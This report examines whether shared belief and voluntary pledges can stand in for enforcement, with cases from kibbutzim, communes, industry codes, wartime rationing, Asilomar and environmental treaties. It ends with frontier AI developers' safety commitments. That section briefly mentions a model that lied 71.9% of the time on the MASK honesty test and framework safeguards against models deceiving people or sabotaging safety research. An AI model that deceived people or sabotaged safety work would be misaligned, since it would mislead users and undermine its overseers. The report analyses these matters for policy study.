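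In the early 1980s, many kibbutzim borrowed heavily when inflation was very high. When the government brought inflation down in 1985, real interest rates rose sharply and these kibbutzim could not repay their loans. Living standards fell and many members left. From the late 1990s, most kibbutzim began to pay members according to their work, while keeping a safety net for those who earned little. By the early 2010s, only about a quarter still shared equally.

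A calculation shows how a debt can undo the effect of a shared belief. Suppose the ten members of a kibbutz would earn 60, 70, 80 and so on up to 150 in the city, and produce the same amounts on the kibbutz. They share equally, so each gets 105. Each also values communal life and its ideals at 50, so staying is worth 155 to the most productive member, who could earn 150 in the city. If the kibbutz then has to pay a bank 100 a year, each share falls to 95, staying is worth only 145, and that member does better by leaving.

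| Members remaining | Income per member after the debt | Value of staying | Highest outside wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95 | 145 | 150 |
| 9 | 89 | 139 | 140 |
| 8 | 82.5 | 132.5 | 130 |

The most productive member leaves because of the debt. The second leaves only because the first has gone, since there is now less income to share and the same debt to pay. The other eight stay, but if their children valued the communal ideals at 45 instead of 50, the next most productive would leave too. The two members left because the outside wage exceeded what their belief in equality was worth to them, although nobody in this example broke a rule or stopped believing in equality.

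Kibbutzim in worse financial trouble moved further from equal sharing, while wealthier ones and those in the more strongly socialist federation kept it longer. Ideology therefore mattered, but mostly within limits set by material conditions. The financial crisis is an imperfect test, because the founders' grandchildren were less idealistic than the founders and wages for skilled work in Israeli cities were rising at about the same time.

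Incentives also affected behaviour that ideology had once seemed to govern. Abramitzky and Lavy (2014) found that teenagers did better at school after their kibbutz began to pay members according to their work. The change gave the teenagers a financial reason to study. Their earlier results were presumably not due to a lack of belief in the kibbutz's ideology.

### Religious and secular communes

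In the nineteenth century, hundreds of American communes tried to hold property in common or live by some other shared ideal. The Welsh industrialist Robert Owen founded the New Harmony community in Indiana on secular principles in 1825. It admitted almost anyone who came, and it broke up within about two years. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, kept some of their communities going for more than a century.

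*Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) compared 30 religious and 53 secular communes. It counted the burdensome demands each commune made of its members, such as giving up alcohol, meat, jewellery, private property or contact with outsiders. Religious communes made more than twice as many demands on average as secular ones and lasted longer. Religious communes that made more demands also outlasted those that made fewer, but the number of demands made no difference among secular communes.

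One explanation for the first result is that pointless-looking sacrifices keep out free riders. Suppose life in a commune is worth 10 to anyone who is admitted, believer or not. If the only requirement is to sign a pledge, everyone will sign. If members must also give up drink, fashionable clothes and their old friends, the loss might be 4 for a believer, who thinks these things sinful anyway, and 12 for someone who only wants free meals. The believer still gains 6 by joining, but the other person would lose 2 and stays away, so a sacrifice is harder to fake than the firms' promises about the lake.

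Sosis and Bressler found that demanding sacrifices from members worked less well in secular communes than in religious ones, though the same logic should apply to both. They suggest that religious demands work better because their justification is beyond argument. A member of a secular commune who has to give up coffee can ask what good it does and may decide it does none, whereas a Shaker who believes that God requires celibacy can't check that belief against results. The sacred meaning of a sacrifice may strengthen members' commitment as well as reveal it.

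The comparison is limited because survival does not show that members obeyed the rules. A commune can last even when many members secretly break them. Longer-lived communes also had more time to adopt rules and leave records of them. And the communes chose their own rules, so the stricter ones may have lasted because they had more devoted founders or better land. Still, land alone does not easily explain the difference between religious and secular communes, which suggests that an ideology's content matters as well as its intensity. Religious ideology worked best, but it is also the kind most rule-makers are least able to supply, since a body such as a fisheries ministry cannot make its landing obligation sacred.

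### How much of this was enforcement

Besides sharing beliefs, the longest-lived communities chose whom to admit and could expel people. Their members could see one another at work, and most could not have done vastly better elsewhere. Some of these conditions let neighbours enforce the rules in place of police.

In communities such as Oneida and the kibbutzim, members enforced much of the daily discipline themselves. They detected violations by watching one another. At Oneida, a religious commune in New York State, members sat in silence while others listed their faults, a practice they called mutual criticism. Communities could also expel members, a severe penalty for somebody who had given up property, friends and a trade to join. A kibbutz seldom had to expel anyone, but the threat alone may have been enough. The rule that leavers forfeited their share of the common property made the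 threat stronger, whatever its purpose.

Belief in a God who sees every breach is harder to classify. A Shaker who obeys for fear of hell expects to be caught and punished for disobeying. Yet persuasion alone created this fear, and the community pays nobody to watch or punish. One could fairly call this a success for persuasion in reducing the cost of enforcement, but it does not show whether people will obey without fear.

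Selective entry reduces the conflict of interest before a rule applies, without punishing anyone for breaking it, so it isn't enforcement. A commune that admits only believers, and loses members who stop believing, will show high compliance even if it never changes anyone's mind. Similar outside wages also reduce the conflict. A kibbutz engineer who could earn only a little more in Tel Aviv gave up little for equality, so the ideology had to make up for only a small loss. Many engineers left when the wage gap widened.

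Ideology led the founders to join, often for a harder life than they could have had elsewhere, and for several decades it led members to accept less than they could have earned outside. None of these devices explains that sacrifice, since neighbours could shame a member into milking the cows but couldn't make a talented one stay. Ideology sustained it among people who had chosen one another.

Most shared rules have to bind people who did not choose one another. Fishing fleets that share a sea, for example, cannot choose which skippers fish there, and a skipper who leaves the industry's agreement can keep fishing. In *Cooperation and the In-Group–Out-Group Bias* (2006), Bradley Ruffle and Richard Sosis tested whether kibbutz members' cooperation extended to outsiders. Members played an anonymous game in which two people each decided how much to take from a common pool of money. They took less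 when the other player came from a kibbutz, even if the two would never meet. Because the game was anonymous, neighbours' disapproval cannot explain this restraint. When the other player came from a city, kibbutz members were no more cooperative than city residents were.

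## Voluntary codes and appeals in industry and between states

Companies and states cannot choose their competitors or neighbours, so they lack the kibbutz's main advantage of selecting its members. They can also lose far more than a laboratory subject by keeping a rule that their rivals break. They have nevertheless signed many codes and treaties that carry no penalties. The most useful studies of these agreements compare signatories with non-signatories.

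### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, so the whole industry suffered. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of it fell from 30% to 14%. Even a company with clean plants was harmed by its competitors' accidents, which made the industry's reputation a shared resource, like a fishery.

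The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, introduced a code called Responsible Care in 1989, which all its members had to adopt. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes its ten principles and more than 100 management practices. The code required a company to have a programme for reducing waste, but not to reduce it by any particular amount. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but had never done so.

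The association relied on thousands of meetings a year, at which good performers could teach poor ones and mildly embarrass them. To see whether this worked, King and Lenox used emissions data that 3,606 plants had to report to the federal government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and type.

Members polluted more than comparable non-members when the programme began. King and Lenox had expected this, because dirty firms have the most to gain from a badge that makes all firms look alike. Members also improved no faster than non-members. In some statistical models they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between firms.

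After 1990, non-members cut their toxicity-weighted emissions faster than before, while members continued at about the same pace. Perhaps public pressure had shifted to the companies outside the scheme. Without this comparison, the code would have seemed very successful, because the industry as a whole cut its emissions by nearly half over the period. The study cannot rule out that members reported their emissions more carefully, or did better on matters such as emergency planning.

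From 2005 the association made its members hire independent auditors, but this did not supply the missing detection. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, a draft of a later article, explain that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, not how much its plants emitted.

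Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents either.

The chemical industry still runs Responsible Care. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists a 6% fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but gives no figure for other companies. Much of what members once promised is now compulsory. By 2002, according to the 2013 draft, laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988.

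### The 33/50 programme

The US government's 33/50 programme, from the same years, has a better reputation. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from their 1988 level by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Unlike Responsible Care, the programme had a numerical goal. It had no penalties for refusing to join or for dropping out. Of the 10,167 companies the EPA eventually invited, 1,294 joined. The country reached the 50% goal a year early.

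| | Change in reported releases, 1990–1996 |
|---|---|
| The 17 chemicals, companies that joined | −59% |
| The 17 chemicals, companies that did not join | −43% |
| Other reported toxic chemicals | −25% |

These figures come from *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (2008). Innes and Sam warn there that the companies that joined may have been more likely to cut pollution anyway. After adjusting for this in a sample of 319 manufacturers, they still credited the programme with cuts equal to more than 45% of participants' 1990 emissions, most of them in its first year.

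Other economists disagree. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, studied 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined the 33/50 program. Some of the plants had also made their own commitment to the EPA, but this made no difference to their emissions. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, also used plant-level data, but found that participants cut their releases significantly faster than non-participants.

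The choice of comparison may explain part of this disagreement. A company that kept its promise by cleaning up whichever plants were cheapest to clean, whether or not they had signed, would look like a failure in Vidovic and Khanna's study. But a study that compares joiners with companies that refused may count cuts the joiners had already planned as effects of the programme.

Even if the programme worked, persuasion may not be the reason. The EPA told companies that joining would bring no relief from normal enforcement, but Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995 joining had reduced inspections of a company's plants by 37% and the likelihood of an enforcement action by 44%, beyond any reduction due to its lower pollution. Companies that had faced an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 were 12 percentage points more likely to join, in a sample where about half did. Companies also joined more often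 in states with many members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, which Innes and Sam interpret as an attempt to prevent stricter laws.

If companies expected this treatment, the programme was closer to a bargain than to an appeal. They offered lower emissions and received fewer inspections. This may have benefited both sides, and perhaps people living near the plants, but the bargain was possible only because companies were already subject to inspection.

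### American petrol rationing

During the Second World War, the United States government tried persuasion, penalties and a mixture of both on the same problem within about two years. In spring 1941, before the country entered the war, it lent Britain a fifth of the tankers that carried oil to the East Coast. Harold Ickes, the official in charge of petroleum, asked drivers to avoid unnecessary trips. American Heritage's *Sorry No Gas* recounts that they largely ignored him. New Jersey's legislature condemned the request as a threat to tourism.

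On 31 July Ickes declared voluntary rationing a failure and asked the oil industry to close 100,000 filling stations overnight, according to *Petrol Rationing* (1941), in the Wairarapa Times-Age. Time magazine reported soon afterwards that the savings were far short of the one-third he wanted. In 1941, the country's cars used over 10% more fuel than in 1940.

The appeals of 1941 were not a fair test of patriotism, because America was at peace, storage tanks in Texas were full, and the shortage ended when Britain returned the tankers. But officials fared little better after Pearl Harbor, when German submarines were sinking tankers off the coast. *The Black Market* (2009), a history on a motoring blog, quotes an official who admitted that "the public failed to respond" to a new campaign in early 1942. He blamed the government's earlier assurances that fuel was abundant. Speakers are less credible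 when they have recently said the opposite, even if they have no conflict of interest.

Compulsory petrol coupons began in 17 eastern states in May 1942 and covered the whole country from December, partly to save rubber tyres. Civilian consumption fell by 20% in 1942 and by another 20% in 1943. Smaller petrol supplies in the East, a lower speed limit and 3.7 million fewer cars on the road also contributed. Still, average mileage per car dropped from 9,663 in 1941 to 6,366 in 1943, a much larger change than any appeal had achieved.

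In a July 1942 survey, 70% of Americans approved of petrol rationing. Many of them must have ignored the earlier requests to drive less. That was not necessarily hypocritical, because a driver who stayed at home in 1941 saved the country very little fuel while the neighbours kept driving. Persuasion seems to have won support for compulsory rationing more easily than it changed how people drove.

People then found ways round the coupons. Thieves robbed local rationing boards 650 times in the first 18 months, and counterfeiters turned from banknotes to petrol coupons. The lowest estimate of the black market's share of civilian supplies is about 5% at its peak, and the highest is 8%. The authorities took coupons from 32,500 drivers and closed more than 4,000 filling stations. They had the least success enforcing a ban on pleasure driving in the East, which required inspectors to judge why people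 were driving. Chester Bowles, who later ran the rationing system, called the ban unenforceable, and the government dropped it after eight months.

Bowles thought that 2% to 5% of the population were inherently dishonest, that 20% would obey any regulation, and that the remaining 75% wanted to be honest but did not want to be suckers. He based these figures on his impressions as an administrator, not on measurements, but Levi describes taxpayers in almost the same terms. American Heritage concludes that most people complied out of patriotism where rationing seemed fair. That may well be true, but the law also required drivers to have coupons to fill their tanks.

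### The Asilomar moratorium

Voluntary restraint worked much better among molecular biologists. By 1973 they could cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, and some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might infect laboratory workers or escape. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. The group could not stop anyone, and the first laboratory to do such an experiment might have made an important discovery. Berg later recalled that scientists grumbled about the pause but universally observed it.

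In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed to let most experiments resume under precautions matched to the danger, and to keep deferring the most dangerous ones. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now opposed restrictions. On the last evening, lawyers warned the scientists that they could face ruinous lawsuits if somebody fell ill, which seems to have helped them reach agreement.

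The pause comes closer than Responsible Care to passing the test for replacing enforcement, because scientists gave up something they wanted even though no authority would have punished them for taking it. But it lasted only seven months, and their interests diverged less than their rivalry suggests. They would have been the first to catch anything that escaped, and all had reason to fear that an accident would lead politicians to regulate their work. The pause also left the laboratories in roughly the same positions relative to one another. Breaches would have been hard to hide, since a scientist who wanted credit for a discovery had to publish it, and colleagues who had waited would have been unhappy.

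Later restraint was backed by control over funding. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of this research, issued guidelines that its grant-holders had to follow. The rules could put researchers at a disadvantage. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard, which was racing to produce human insulin in bacteria, had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research site. Its rivals at Genentech used artificially made DNA, to which the strictest rules did not apply, and produced the insulin first.

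Compliance was no longer perfect. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco used a piece of bacterial DNA before the institutes had approved it, then destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved one. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's permission, and lost research funding as a result. The funding rules probably restrained people who would not have kept complying with Berg's letter for years. They had less influence on private companies, which did not depend on government grants.

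### Why states keep treaties

States have no common funder that can cut them off, yet they comply with most of their treaties. *On Compliance*, by the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes (1993), gives three reasons. States negotiate treaties that suit their interests, following settled rules saves them the effort of recalculating every decision, and their officials generally feel obliged to keep agreements. Chayes and Chayes conceded that some governments cheat deliberately, but thought most breaches have other causes.

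One cause of non-compliance is ambiguity. If a treaty requires "appropriate measures" against river pollution, two governments can honestly disagree about whether one of them has complied. Another is incapacity, as when a poor country bans trade in ivory but cannot pay enough customs officers. Governments may also need time to change their laws and industries. A penalty would do little about any of these. Chayes and Chayes proposed clearer rules, public reporting, technical help and continuing discussion in which states must justify their conduct to each other. They added that treaties rarely authorise sanctions and that states rarely use them, partly because sanctions also hurt those who impose them.

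Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that this good record might reflect shallow treaties. They also argued that the deeper an agreement is, the more a state gains by breaking it, and so the stronger the enforcement it needs. A study of shallow treaties would therefore find that enforcement hardly matters, even if deeper treaties depend on it.

Their objection is hard to test because states choose which treaties to join. Beth Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that countries that promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain foreign payments mostly kept their word. Jana von Stein (2005) argued in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* that much of this compliance reflected which countries chose to make the promise, rather than the effect of the promise itself. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared signatories with similar countries that had not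 signed, and still found that signing had an effect. Promises probably do constrain states somewhat, but less than a simple count of kept promises suggests.

Oil tankers are a cleaner comparison, because two rules applied to the same ships. Crews used to wash out their tanks at sea, and treaties limited how much oil they could discharge. Later treaties also required owners to fit equipment that reduced the need for discharges. Ronald Mitchell (1994) found in *Regime Design Matters* that crews often broke the discharge limits, which nobody could easily check in mid-ocean. Nearly all owners fitted the equipment, although it was expensive. A tanker without it could not get the certificates it needed to trade, and inspectors could see the equipment in port. Owners understood both rules and could have obeyed both, so neither unclear rules nor an inability to comply explains the difference.

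### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the most successful environmental treaty, offers evidence for both sides of this debate. Governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer and were used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. Later amendments turned the limits into a ban. Every country has joined the treaty, and together they have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers.

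Persuasion mattered at the start, when scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica and soon traced it to CFCs. Their findings changed what governments believed about their own interests. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett cites American government estimates that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if it acted alone, mainly by preventing skin cancers. The United States was therefore in a similar position to the firm that learns that treating its waste is worth more to it than the treatment costs, but other countries had less to gain from the treaty.

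The treaty made staying out less attractive by requiring members to stop trading CFCs, and some products containing them, with countries that had not joined. Suppose a country would save $60 million by staying out but lose $1 million in exports for each member that refused to trade with it. It would stay out if 40 countries had joined, but join if 80 had. Barrett argues that this threat helped to make joining the best choice for each country once enough others had joined. Because nearly every country joined, members hardly had to carry out the threat, so an observer who counted only sanctions would have missed its effect.

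China and India would not join without money. In 1990 the richer members set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, and both joined within two years. In this report's terms that was compensation, not persuasion, although it fits Chayes and Chayes's advice to help states that cannot comply on their own. The treatment of Russia also fits that advice. In 1995 Russia announced that it could not stop producing CFCs in time. The other members restricted its CFC exports, and foreign donors paid its factories to shut down production, which they did by the end of 2000.

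A later breach is harder to fit into either theory. Stephen Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had risen by about 25% since 2012. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) traced at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. Three decades of worldwide agreement on protecting the ozone layer had not persuaded foam manufacturers there, who kept using the chemical because it was cheap and worked well. The Chinese government may have lacked the capacity to police small factories, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, but the factories were cheating. After the discovery, China stepped up inspections and prosecutions, and emissions fell quickly.

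### The Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 relies much more on persuasion. Each country must submit a plan for its greenhouse gas emissions every five years, but it chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. A compliance committee may help and advise countries but cannot punish them. The negotiators hoped that public reports and comparison with other countries would lead governments to promise more each time.

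This design was partly a response to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which had set binding targets for rich countries. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall later, plus an extra 30%. In 2011, Canada was on course to exceed its target by a wide margin and announced that it would withdraw. Its environment minister said that staying would cost about C$14 billion. A penalty does little to enforce a treaty if a state can avoid it by withdrawing, and a treaty with a stronger penalty may attract few members.

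Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, but some promised very little. Russia first pledged to keep its 2030 emissions to 70% of their 1990 level, but the collapse of Soviet industry had already taken them well below that. Russia could therefore increase its emissions and still keep its promise, which makes this a purer case of shallow cooperation than the hypothetical tariff cut.

Governments had agreed to keep warming well below 2°C. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* estimated that warming would reach 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if they fulfilled all their pledges, and 2.8°C under their existing policies. The pledges were therefore too weak to meet the goal, and governments were not on course to fulfil them.

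Projected warming has fallen since governments adopted the Paris Agreement, when estimates were 3 to 3.5°C. The agreement may have contributed by giving campaigners a standard to hold governments to. But its effect is hard to isolate, because solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became far cheaper in the same years and almost every country joined, leaving few non-members for comparison. The United States has left twice, most recently in January 2026, without facing any penalty under the agreement.

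The Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement differ in more than their enforcement. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could sell substitutes, while whole economies depend on fossil fuels and some countries depend on exporting them. Comparing the treaties therefore does not show that trade measures alone would have made Paris as effective as Montreal. The greater conflict of interest over fossil fuels makes penalties more necessary, but it also makes states less willing to accept them.

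### Persuasion first, with penalties behind it

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed combining persuasion and enforcement in a pyramid of options for regulators. The broad base, where the regulator should do most of its work, consists of advice and persuasion. The levels above it are, in order, warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a company's licence and permanent loss of the licence. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the company does not cooperate, and comes back down when it does.

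They reasoned that companies have mixed motives. Starting with fines may turn a willing company into a resentful one that does only what its lawyers advise. But if a regulator never goes beyond persuasion, some companies will exploit it, and their competitors will notice. Starting gently lets the regulator discover which kind of company it is dealing with, and keeping a severe penalty in reserve gives even a cynical company a reason to listen.

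Persuasion also makes the penalties more credible, because the regulator has to threaten fewer companies with them. Suppose a regulator oversees 100 plants and can prosecute only ten. If it persuades 70 to comply by explaining the rule, and another 22 comply after warning letters, it can prosecute all of the remaining eight. If it persuades only 30, it has to threaten the other 70. It can prosecute at most one in seven of those, and owners who know this may ignore the letters.

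The best-known example of such a system is in the nuclear industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American power companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees's study, which judged the institute highly successful and called the government's nuclear regulator a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its findings to that regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King argues more generally in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that effective schemes discipline members through outside pressure or the threat of regulation. The nuclear companies were also few and hardly competed with one another, so penalties may not fully explain the difference from Responsible Care.

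Braithwaite and Toni Makkai looked for the same mechanisms in Australian nursing homes. Whether a home met the standards had little to do with how likely or severe its managers thought a penalty would be. Homes whose managers felt the inspectors trusted them had improved more by a later inspection. These results favour starting with persuasion, but they come from places where inspectors visited regularly and the government could withdraw funding.

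Robert Baldwin and Julia Black (2008) set out several objections in *Really Responsive Regulation*. A regulator that sees a small firm once in five years cannot escalate step by step. Some firms break rules because they are confused or lack money, and tougher penalties would not help them. Starting with persuasion may be reckless where one breach could be catastrophic. The penalty at the top of the pyramid can also be too drastic to use. The managers of a city's only water company, for example, know that the government can hardly close it.

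Between states, the pyramid usually has no top, but the parties to an agreement could pay for an enforcer themselves. In the example of the lake, at least six firms must treat their waste before each recovers its cost of 6. If each also has to pay 2 for inspectors, the number rises to eight. McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008), in *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions*, reasoned that groups which had to pay for enforcement would therefore need to be larger and would achieve more. In their laboratory experiment, such groups achieved less. They formed less often, and a significant number of members cheated even though the expected fine made cheating unprofitable. Requiring every player to join before an agreement took effect helped groups to form and raised total contributions, but members cheated as often as before.

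## How AI developers have kept voluntary safety commitments

Frontier AI developers made their first joint promises to governments with no inspectors or fines to enforce them, as chemical companies had done under Responsible Care. Unlike the nuclear operators, AI developers compete hard for the same customers.

### Promises in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight other companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to look for dangers by attacking their own models before release (red-teaming) and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to guard the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and to reward outsiders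 who reported flaws. The remaining commitments were to help people recognise AI-generated images and sound, report publicly on what models can and cannot do, study the risks to society, and use AI on problems such as detecting cancer. The companies meant to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. The White House set no penalties and no way of checking whether the companies complied.

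At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from countries including the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates promised not to develop or deploy an AI system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Keeping that promise could be very expensive, because a company might have to abandon a model that its rivals were about to match. The companies also agreed to publish safety frameworks. After four more companies had joined, bringing the total to 20, METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that 12 frameworks had been published.

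The French developer Mistral signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave it a failing grade and was still urging it to publish a full framework. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes Mistral's reply that the index penalises companies that release their weights openly, whose customers can add their own safety controls.

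### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the 16 signatories' promises with what each company had published about its conduct by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from insiders. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own documents gave enough evidence that it had done what the indicator required, and 0 otherwise.

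The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the first six places. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) therefore averaged a little over 50%.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. The signatories had promised to protect them, not to publish how, and a good security team may prefer to say nothing. Some of the companies also largely do not develop models, as Wang and colleagues point out, so the promise hardly applied to them. High scores should be read with caution too, because they are based on what each company says about itself. The researchers deliberately left out leaks and press reports so that every company controlled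 its own score.

Even an accurate account would not show that the promise had changed a company's behavior. A company might test its models anyway to avoid an embarrassing failure, and the study had no comparison group like the non-members in the research on Responsible Care. The 53% is best read as a measure of disclosure, meaning that an outsider could find evidence that the companies had kept about half of their promises.

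### Why a vague promise is easy to keep

Suppose a developer promises to release a model only if fewer than one in 1,000 attempts to get weapon-making instructions from it succeed. A tester who succeeds in five of 1,000 attempts has shown that the developer broke its promise. If the developer had promised "robust safeguards" instead, it could answer that five in 1,000 is robust, and might well believe it.

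Safety frameworks contain many promises of the second kind. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI pledges not to deploy a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an AI safety forum, says the document leaves very unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse must provide.

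*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) describes a study by Stelling and colleagues as the most thorough assessment of these frameworks to date. The study scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The scores were low partly because the standard was demanding and AI risk management is young. But a company that adopted every good practice that at least one of its peers already follows would score just over half, about three times the median. Much of the vagueness is therefore a choice, since others in the industry have already written firmer commitments.

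Precise commitments can expose a company's failures to keep them, as Anthropic found early on. The first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required it to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months. In a public log of the policy's changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it once finished these tests three days late. It then extended the interval to six months because, it said, rushing made the tests worse. Outsiders can judge both the lapse and the explanation because the policy set a specific interval. Google DeepMind, by contrast, made one of its thresholds less precise. The threshold originally concerned AI that speeds up AI research "substantially", for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. A later version dropped the example and the dates, and the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

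A respectable argument for leaving promises loose is that fixed thresholds can be hard to apply. When Anthropic (2026) explained its February 2026 policy rewrite, it reported that such thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that more powerful models had appeared by the end. A threshold chosen in 2023 may therefore be wrong, which is a good reason to revise it but a weaker reason to let the company that wants to sell the model be the only judge of whether the model has crossed it.

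### When promises met competition

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, keeps a list of changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged breaches of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the list's main cases from 2025 and early 2026.

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The Midas Project argues that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater with a model that acts on a computer by itself. A later xAI model scored 49%, just under the limit.

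Google had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update brought a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think, which then scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked for the new evaluations, Google said that the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's existing evaluations applied. It later added that further tests had confirmed the update was safe. A week afterwards Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the group to suspect that Deep Think had been running on an unannounced model, though this has not been confirmed.

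OpenAI's case came closest to going to court. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that at this level OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, which OpenAI did not appear to have put in place. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure that ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

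None of these companies announced that it was breaking a promise. Each decided for itself what its promise meant, and no outside body could overrule that interpretation before the model went on sale.

Anthropic openly changed its safety commitments. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out the safeguards needed at each level of capability and committed the company to pause if it could not provide them. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, Anthropic stopped requiring them to prevent sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, arguing that such theft contributed little to the dangers the safeguards were meant to address. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the general commitment to pause.

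The company's reasons were that the evidence of danger was ambiguous, that governments had moved slowly, and that it could not meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current text, adds that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

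This is a stronger claim than a free rider's excuse, because Anthropic argues that restraint by one company could do harm, whereas one firm that treats its waste at least makes the lake a little cleaner. If Anthropic is correct, the original promise was a mistake and the company was right to withdraw it. But the argument also favours the company's revenue, and any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals could make it. Every developer may see itself that way.

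Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, offered another defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy, and that the text had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also said that the old rules had put enormous pressure on the company to conclude that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not think it had given in. In the comments, one critic recalled Anthropic employees calling the policy an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, disliked the change but thought it more honest to cancel a promise in public than to break it quietly later.

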